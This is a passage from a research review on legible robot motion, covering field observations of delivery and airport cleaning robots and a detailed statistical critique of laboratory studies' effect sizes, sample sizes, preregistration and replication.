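In 15.5 hours, passers-by helped the robot 29 times. Based on the researchers' estimates of foot traffic, about 13,000 people walked past, roughly 450 for each time someone helped. Most did not notice the robot. Of 21 people who noticed it but moved on, nine had not realized that it needed help. Two thought the flag was a greeting, and three thought the beep was only meant to draw attention or warn people not to bump into the robot.

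The researchers added the signals one after another, so the study has no controlled comparison. At the first location, people helped eight times in 3.5 hours without the flag and six times in 3 hours with it. At the second, they helped four times in 2.5 hours with the flag alone and six times in 3 hours with the flag and the beep. More people glanced at the robot after the researchers added the beep, but there were too few instances of help to show that the beep made people help more.

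Cheon and Shin (2026), in *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By*, followed delivery robots for a week at each of two sites in Seoul, where robots had operated for more than a year and were no longer a novelty. The robots rarely moved aside. They sounded a car horn or played a recorded request to let them pass, and people made way. Cheon and Shin did not compare the two sounds with each other or with silence. People may have made way because they understood where the robot was going, or just because they saw that it would not move aside.

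*When Hospital Robots Ask Staff for Help* (2026) summarizes hospital studies that are mainly about work routines. Mutlu and Forlizzi found that one hospital unit welcomed a delivery robot while another resented it, and that the difference depended on the staff's workload and how often the robot interrupted them. In another study, nurses in nuclear medicine worked with a delivery robot and a messaging app for seven months, but this did not directly change how far they walked or how stressed they were. A more legible path might make such a robot easier to pass, but staff would still have to stop work whenever it needed their help.

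### Many goals, distraction and viewpoint

In the laboratory, researchers have tested some of the differences from field conditions one at a time, including the number of possible goals. A robot arm in an experiment often has only two, while one of the Seoul sites had 31 pick-up points. Schmidt-Wolf and colleagues tested part of this difference by putting 20 objects on a table instead of five, which made people's guesses much less accurate. Pedestrians have an easier task in one respect, because they rarely need to know the delivery address, only what the robot will do in the next few meters.

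Attention also differs outside the laboratory. At the busier Seoul site, the robots stood only 72 cm tall, and hurried commuters often avoided them at the last moment. *Is Robot Labor Labor?* (2026), which draws on the same fieldwork, describes people stopping abruptly because they were looking down at their phones. The second experiment in *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* tested distraction separately, but its participants knew that a robot was coming, and the distracted participants walked more slowly than the attentive group. The commuters were both distracted and in a hurry, and no study seems to have tested hurry separately.

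Researchers have also varied the viewpoint, using different camera angles on robot arms and different seats for people watching a robot waiter. In public, many people see the robot from different places at once, and some can't see it at all. *External Human-Machine Interface on Delivery Robots* (2021) points out that changing daylight and objects in the way can make some displays unsuitable outdoors. Amazon's workers worried about robots coming out of aisles or around corners. Even a legible path can't warn someone who can't see the robot, so the workers suggested sounds and a beacon light at the end of the aisle.

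### Groups and changes of plan

Other differences have had little or no separate testing. *Walking with Robots* (Brown, Pelikan and Broth, 2026) shows several of them in six hours of video of two cleaning robots at a large European airport. The study had no comparison condition, and the researchers chose clips that showed the robots' difficulties clearly, so it doesn't show how common they are.

In one clip, a robot heads for the gap between the first and second of three people waiting at a café. They move apart to let it through, but it stops and wiggles from side to side. The second person makes even more room. The robot then turns away and goes around the end of the line, where the third person has to get out of its way.

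The robot's intention was clear enough at first for people to act on it. The problem was that it tried to drive through a queue and then gave up. Researchers have studied groups of three in the laboratory, around the robot that poured water and in the 2019 crowd experiment, but they had assembled those groups themselves. No experiment seems to have tested whether legible motion works differently for a queue, or for a parent and child, than for the same number of unconnected people.

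In another clip, a robot stops in front of two pairs of travelers, who stop as well. After a few seconds they start to walk around it. The robot then sets off again into the path of a mother and child, who have to hurry to get past. The travelers have no way to tell whether the robot is giving way or is stuck.

Robots also change plans for reasons that bystanders can't see. ABC7 San Francisco's *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026) reports that several delivery robots rerouted simultaneously as they left their station and ended up clustered on the sidewalk.

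Legible motion could make a robot's change of plan worse, because people commit earlier to the original plan. Suppose the arm in the two-cup example switches to the left cup halfway through its reach. After the bowed path, the observer is 82% sure of the wrong cup, compared with 71% after the direct path. The hand also has 29.7 cm left to travel instead of 25.0 cm. Related studies have tested contradictory signals and a simulated robot that broke its promise to go first, but no experiment seems to have had a robot start a legible movement in front of people and then abandon it.

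### People who never agreed to take part

Hundreds of people passed the airport robots, so the researchers could not practically ask each of them for consent. They had the airport's permission, wore signs, filmed openly and blurred faces. In Sydney, Yu and colleagues asked for consent only from the people they interviewed.

People in a laboratory have agreed to meet a robot and usually try to do what the researchers ask, but passers-by have no such obligation and may not cooperate even when a robot makes its intention clear. Nine of the 21 people in Sydney who noticed the robot and moved on had understood that it was in difficulty. Five of those nine thought they weren't supposed to interact with someone else's property.

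Researchers don't seem to have tested this difference in the laboratory for legible motion specifically. Participants who have consented can't fully stand in for people who haven't, but researchers could at least stage an unannounced encounter, for example in the corridor leading to a supposed experiment, and explain it afterward.

### Why field comparisons are difficult

*Out of my way* (2020), a study in which a remote-controlled robot moved through the crowd at office parties, explains part of the difficulty of studying robots outside the laboratory. Groups differ in size, and the same people may turn up in more than one condition, which limits the use of strong statistical tests. Even researchers with robots already in a building may prefer a more controlled space. *Interaction and Autonomy in RoboCup@Home and Building-Wide Intelligence* (2018) describes a fleet intended for everyday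 use in a computer science department, but the team tested the robots' turn signals in a hallway made of cubicle furniture. The lane-changing experiment appears to have used the same setup.

A company could instead use its robots' logs to compare trips with and without a signal. *Estimating the Causal Impact of Social Navigation Signals in Corridor Scenarios* (Baldo, Castri and colleagues, 2026) shows how this comparison can mislead. In 100 simulated trips through a corridor, the robot sometimes used a light to ask people to make way. It reached its goal in time on 63% of the trips with the signal and 84% of those without it, so the signal looked harmful.

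The robot signaled with a light only when the way seemed blocked, and sometimes suitcases were blocking it, so the signal could not clear the way. Once the researchers accounted for the luggage, they found that the signal helped. The simulated pedestrians always obeyed it, so the study does not show how well such a light would work on real people.

Logs would mislead in the same way if a robot exaggerated its path only in crowded places. A company could avoid this by choosing the kind of motion at random for each trip. In *Developing autonomous behaviors for a consumer robot to hang out near people*, Lee, Atrash and colleagues compared ways of moving over long periods in people's homes. Their robot was better at staying near household members than one using a baseline method. A similar trial on a sidewalk would need two kinds of motion that are both safe for pedestrians who never agreed to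 take part.

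## Effect sizes, statistical weaknesses and replication

No field study has compared legible and efficient motion, so estimates of how much legible motion helps must come from laboratory and video experiments. The table lists the main ones. It includes no handover experiments because researchers have rarely tested exaggerated paths in handovers.

| Study | People and design | Compared with | Outcome | Difference with legible motion | Interval or p-value |
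|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013 | 432 recruited for two tasks, between-subjects, video | Direct reach | Score for a quick, correct guess | 6.75 against 5.73 (better) | p = 0.019 |
| Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013 | 297, between-subjects, video | Direct path | Same kind of score | Higher; choice of path explains about a fifth of the variation | Significant for caps of 20 or more |
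| Dragan and colleagues, 2015 | 18, within-subjects | Predictable reach | Coordination time | 33% shorter | p = 0.01 |
| The same | The same | The same | Total task time | Slightly shorter | p = 0.27 |
| Faria and colleagues, 2017 | 33 in groups of three, within-subjects | Predictable movement | Median time to realize "it is serving me" | 0.37 s longer | Not significant |
| Chang and colleagues, 2018 | 18, within-subjects | Direct movement | Time to start toward a bin | No clear difference | p < 0.09 |
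| Kebüde and colleagues, 2018 | 30, within-subjects, video | Plain reach | Share of video watched, with wrong guesses scored as 1 | 0.629 against 0.533 (worse) | – |
| Howell and colleagues, 2023 | 40, between-subjects | Straight reach | Comfort | No clear difference | p = 0.57 |
| Amirian and colleagues, 2024 | 132, between-subjects, video | Same planner without legibility terms | Score from 0 to 1 for correct answers | About 0.80 against 0.55 | 0.75–0.85 and 0.5–0.6 |
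| Wang and colleagues, 2025 | 60, between-subjects | Predictable movement | Time until correction | 0.1 s later (competent robot), 0.5 s later (incompetent robot) | Not significant |
| Liu and colleagues, 2026 | 15, within-subjects | Standard assistance | Control effort | 27% lower | p = 0.004 |
| The same | The same | The same | Duration of the reach | 12% longer | p < 0.001 |
| *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, 2026, attentive people | 45, within-subjects | No legibility term | Conflict-resolution time | 1.35 s longer (better) | 1.29–1.96 s and −0.05–0.62 s |
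| The same, distracted people | 45, within-subjects | No legibility term | Conflict-resolution time | 1.54 s longer (better) | p < 0.01 |
| Cohen and colleagues, 2026 | 210, ten clips each, video | No signal | Correct predictions | 44% against 14% (better) | p < 0.001 |

The hallway rows are for Social Momentum, the strategy that did best on this measure. Cohen's robot signaled with its posture and never exaggerated its path.

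### Why an average would mislead

These outcomes include times, scores, ratings and percentages, and the comparison motion differs from row to row. Even the two most similar figures, 33% less coordination time and 27% less control effort, cannot be meaningfully averaged, because one is about waiting and the other about pushing a joystick.

Researchers who combine studies usually get around this by dividing each difference by the standard deviation, a measure of how much people vary, but that doesn't work well here either. In the shared-autonomy study, average control effort fell from 19.96 to 14.50, with standard deviations of 10.39 and 13.41, a drop of about 0.46 standard deviations. The reach took 1.22 seconds longer, an increase of about 0.94 standard deviations. The drop in effort is more than twice the increase in time when both are percentages, but only about half of it in standard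 deviations. This is because people differ a lot in how hard they push a joystick, while a robot limited to 5 cm per second takes about the same time with everyone.

The hallway intervals in the table describe the average for each strategy, not the difference between two strategies. Social Momentum's interval (1.29 to 1.96 seconds) overlaps with the adaptive-side strategy's (0.82 to 1.50), but the difference is still significant because the same people walked with both.

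For two of the five hallway strategies ("no legibility term" and "destination"), the interval also extends below zero, although conflict-resolution time can't be negative. All five intervals are almost equally wide, so the analysis seems to have used a statistical model in which times vary as much around 0.1 seconds as around 1.6 seconds. The ranking of the strategies is more trustworthy than the exact limits of the intervals.

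### Fifty-four times from 18 people

Dragan and colleagues report their main test of coordination time as F(2, 51) = 52.06. F compares the differences between the three motions with the remaining random variation. The second number in brackets, the degrees of freedom for that variation, reflects how many independent observations the test assumed. Eighteen people each completed the test order with all three motions, which gives 54 coordination times. If each time had come from a different person, the second number would be 54 − 3 = 51, as reported. Because the same 18 people were measured three times, it should be (18 − 1) × (3 − 1) = 34.

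The analysis probably ignored which times came from the same person. The paper calls the test a repeated-measures analysis, so the 51 could be a mistake in the write-up. But the paper also reports that the analysis explained 67% of the variation, which is what an analysis of 54 separate people would produce: 2 × 52.06 ÷ (2 × 52.06 + 51) = 0.67. The same calculation also matches the reported figure for total task time.

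A sign test avoids the problem because it uses only which of the two motions each person was faster with. Seventeen of the 18 people were faster with legible motion. If legible and predictable motion were equally good, each person would be equally likely to be faster with either, and the probability of a split at least this lopsided, in either direction, would be 2 × (1 + 18) ÷ 2¹⁸, or about 0.00014. Practice can't explain the result, because the order was balanced and only nine people tried legible motion after predictable motion.

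The main finding still holds. Treating repeated measurements as separate people often makes the evidence from this kind of design look weaker than it is, because differences between quick and slow people are counted as random variation.

That may also explain the odd result for total task time. Fifteen of the 18 people finished sooner with legible motion, and a sign test on that split gives p = 0.0075, while the paper reports p = 0.27. The paper's figure is corrected for comparing three pairs of motions, but multiplying 0.0075 by three still gives a significant p-value of about 0.02.

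The size of the main effect is less certain than its direction. Under the paper's own analysis, p = 0.01 implies a 95% interval of roughly 11% to 55% around the 33% estimate. Comparing each participant with themselves would probably narrow the interval.

### What 1,950 corrections are worth

The correction study has a similar flaw with the opposite effect. When Wang and colleagues tested the timing of corrections, F(2, 1944), they treated about 1,950 corrections from 60 people as independent. Someone who tends to wait will do so repeatedly, so later corrections from that person add little new information.

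The usual adjustment is:

effective number = N ÷ (1 + (m − 1) · ρ)

N is the number of corrections, m is the average number per person, here 32.5, and ρ is the correlation between corrections by the same person. With ρ = 0.2, the denominator is 1 + 31.5 × 0.2 = 7.3, and the 1,950 corrections are worth about 270 independent ones. The 0.2 is an assumption, and the answer depends heavily on it:

| Correlation within a person | Effective number of corrections |
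|---|---|
| 0 | 1,950 |
| 0.05 | about 760 |
| 0.2 | about 270 |
| 0.5 | about 115 |
| 1 | 60 |

Each person saw only one kind of robot, so the F values in this study shrink by roughly the same factor. Three of them come from tests of whether the effect of the robot's competence depended on how it moved. With ρ = 0.2, F falls from 23.4 to 3.2 (p ≈ 0.05) for the time until correction, from 34.7 to 4.8 (p ≈ 0.01) for how much of the path was left, and from 4.8 to 0.7 (far from significant) for how far the robot's apparent goal was from the right one.

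The adjustment also shows that the study can't rule out a small benefit from legible motion, although it found none. With the incompetent robot, people corrected legible movements half a second later than predictable ones. Under the same assumption, the 95% interval around that difference extends about 0.8 seconds in each direction, so legible motion might have made corrections anywhere from 0.3 seconds earlier to 1.3 seconds later.

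The tests of missed and unneeded corrections escape this problem, because they use one rate per person.

### From ranks to an effect size

Liu and colleagues averaged each person's trials before comparing them. For control effort, they report a Wilcoxon signed-rank test on 15 people, with W = 12. The test ranks people by how much their effort changed, from 1 for the smallest change to 15 for the largest. It then adds up the ranks separately for people whose effort rose and those whose effort fell, and W is the smaller total.

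The ranks from 1 to 15 add up to 120, so if W is 12, the other total is 108. The rank-biserial correlation is the difference between the two totals as a share of the whole:

(108 − 12) ÷ 120 = 0.80

The effect size would be 1 if everyone had used less effort with legible assistance, and 0 if the two totals had been equal. The calculation assumes that nobody's effort was the same in both conditions, because the test drops such people. The reported p-value of 0.004 supports this assumption, since the exact value for W = 12 is 0.0043 with 15 people and 0.0085 with 14.

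With a correlation of 0.80, between 11 and 14 of the 15 people used less effort. The ranks of those who used more effort add up to 12, which could come from one person with a fairly large change or from as many as four with small ones. The correlation doesn't mean that effort fell by 80% or that 80% of people benefited.

The same formula gives 1.00 for the duration of the reach, in favor of standard assistance, because everyone was slower with legible motion. By this measure, the increase in time was more consistent than the reduction in effort, which is easy to miss when the paper compares a 12% increase with a 27% reduction.

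### Weak baselines and ambiguous scenes

A large difference can come from a poor comparison, such as the worst-case functional path in the tea-order experiment. If that path was the least legible of five whose legibility scores followed a bell curve, it would on average have been about 1.2 standard deviations less legible than a typical path.

Wallkotter and colleagues criticize the more common habit of judging a planner by a single movement between two fixed points. People use planners because they don't know in advance which movements a robot will have to make.

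Adding participants doesn't solve this, because a p-value reflects how results vary between people, not between table setups. The study in which 297 people watched a dot move toward one of two goals gives a fairly precise result for that scene, but it doesn't show whether the result would hold if the goals were elsewhere.

Researchers also choose scenes in which a direct movement is hard to read. In Liu's simulation, the two objects were only about two degrees apart as seen from the starting point, compared with 28 degrees for the cups in this report's worked example. The real boxes were 8 cm apart, and the first part of the reach was nearly identical for both, according to the paper. In the tea-order experiment, the main result comes from the one order in four that the researchers designed to be ambiguous.

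Testing legible motion on ambiguous reaches is reasonable if the aim is to find out whether it can help, since it can't help when the goal is already obvious. But the resulting figures overstate the benefit over a working day. If a quarter of a robot's reaches are ambiguous, and legible motion saves 33% of the coordination time on those and nothing on the rest, the average saving is about 8%, assuming all reaches would otherwise take the same coordination time.

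### Who took part

Many participants came from universities. Those in the first hallway experiment had an average age of 22 and rated their familiarity with robotics at 3.7 out of 5, and those in the second were similar. The correction study also recruited from a university community. Its participants had an average age of 27.5, and it excluded anyone who couldn't stand for up to an hour.

Using students as participants probably affects some results more than others. There is no obvious reason why students should read a bend in a robot's path very differently from other adults. But older pedestrians may need more time to step aside, and people elsewhere may prefer to pass on the other side. People who know that robots usually take the shortest path may also learn more from an exaggerated path than newcomers would.

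The tea-order sample was more varied, though small. The 18 participants, aged 18 to 61, came from the local community, and only five had a technical background.

The mismatch between participants and intended users is clearest in the shared-autonomy study. Liu and colleagues designed their method for people with motor impairments, but the paper doesn't say that any of the participants had one. Someone who finds a joystick tiring might save more effort than these participants did, but might also find it harder to correct the robot when its prediction is wrong.

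### Small samples and many outcomes

According to *Detecting The Corruption Of Online Questionnaires By Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an analysis of papers from human-robot interaction conferences in 2016 found that most reported studies with fewer than 20 participants. Small studies can easily miss a real effect. Leichtmann, Nitsch and Mara (2022) explain in *Crisis Ahead?* that such studies also exaggerate the effects they do find.

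Suppose legible motion saves 0.3 seconds, and a small study measures the saving with a standard error of 0.3 seconds. The measured saving would have to be at least 0.59 seconds to be significant. Every significant result in favor of legible motion would therefore be about twice the true saving or more, and the most accurate estimates would not be significant.

Measuring many outcomes adds to the problem. If a study runs five tests, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. The tea-order study used a questionnaire to measure the five main personality traits and found that extroverts were less likely to prefer legible motion (r = −0.49, p = 0.04). With five traits tested, this may be a false alarm. The study had only 18 participants, so the 95% interval for the strength of the correlation is wide, from about 0.03 to 0.78. Leichtmann and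 colleagues cite a recommendation of about 250 people for a stable estimate of a correlation. Dragan and colleagues themselves say that the finding needs more research.

The first hallway experiment had 12 planned measures. If the strategies had made no difference and the measures were unrelated, the chance of at least one false positive would be 46%. The researchers corrected for comparing ten pairs of strategies, and several of their results are too strong to be false positives. But a single difference with p just under 0.05, such as the one in frustration, deserves less confidence than the overall pattern.

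In the correction study, participants filled in questionnaires on trust, workload, usability and how much agency they saw in the robot, but the main text gives no results for any of them. A comparison of trust between legible and predictable motion would have been useful.

Wallkotter and colleagues show how researchers can choose a sample size in advance. They calculated that they needed 506 people to detect the size of effect they had chosen, then added 26% to allow for failed attention checks, which gave 640. Recruiting that many people is much easier online than in a study with a robot that can serve one person at a time.

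### Plans fixed in advance

Researchers preregister a study by publishing their hypotheses, main outcomes and planned analysis before they collect data. This makes it harder to try several analyses and report only the one that worked, or to present an unexpected result as a prediction. According to *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026), one of the main platforms now hosts more than 100,000 public registrations.

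The papers on the tea orders, shared autonomy and the hallway don't mention a preregistration, so readers can't check whether the researchers changed their plans. The hallway paper discloses that conflict-resolution time was added later. An earlier four-page version didn't include it, and the full paper labels that analysis as exploratory.

The tea-order paper lists its hypotheses and reports where they failed. But its performance hypothesis is only that motion type will affect the collaboration "objectively", which covers coordination time, total task time and concurrent motion. A preregistration would have had to name one of these measures as the main test.

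### Direct replications

In a direct replication, researchers repeat an experiment as closely as they can with new people. Psychologists did this for 100 studies in a project published in 2015. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* reports that 97% of the original studies had found significant results but only 36% of the replications did, and that the effects in the replications were about half as large.

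Human-robot interaction has no comparable project. Leichtmann and colleagues conclude that its user studies often share the problems behind psychology's replication failures, including small samples, weak theory and incomplete reporting. The few replications have had mixed results. *A Systematic Review on Reproducibility in Child-Robot Interaction* (2023) describes one in which a significant effect disappeared with a larger sample.

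According to *Speed Dating with Voice User Interfaces*, replications are rare because laboratories use many different robots, which are often expensive, proprietary or hard to get.

As of late 2026, nobody seems to have published a direct replication of an experiment on legible motion. The second hallway experiment comes closest, since the same researchers used the same robot and hallway with new participants. The strategies ranked in the same order on conflict-resolution time, but the differences in competence ratings did not reappear. Because the new participants were distracted, it's impossible to tell whether the distraction removed those differences or the original differences were partly due to chance.

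### Similar patterns with other robots and tasks

Other studies are conceptual replications, which test the same idea with a different robot and task. A similar result is good evidence that the idea applies beyond the original scene, but a different result is hard to explain. Chang's study had the same number of participants as the tea-order study and used the same two motions, but found only a marginal effect on timing. The original estimate may have been too large, or Chang's participants may have had less reason to hurry. Faria's group found no faster recognition among the people being served, but their study also had three people watching from different sides.

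The positive results need the same caution. Legible motion did better in both Amirian's restaurant videos and Liu's joystick task, but neither study measured how soon a co-worker can start a job that depends on the robot's goal. They support the general claim that people can read exaggerated motion, but they do not test the 33% figure. The two 2013 video studies resemble each other closely, but they share two authors and an observer model, so a replication by an outside group would be a stronger test.

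A direct replication of the tea-order experiment would need more people than the original. If the true effect is as large as the published one, a repeat with 18 people and the same analysis would have about an 86% chance of finding a significant difference between legible and predictable motion. If the effect is half as large, as in the psychology project, the chance falls to about one in three, and researchers would need about 60 people to raise it to 80%.

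The robot would be harder to reproduce because HERB was a research robot, not a product. Another laboratory would have to use a different arm and plan new paths for it. Other experiments would be easier to repeat. The hallway researchers have published their code, and their robot is a commercial model. Wallkotter's group has put videos of its robot's eight reaches online, so anyone could collect a new set of guesses without a robot.
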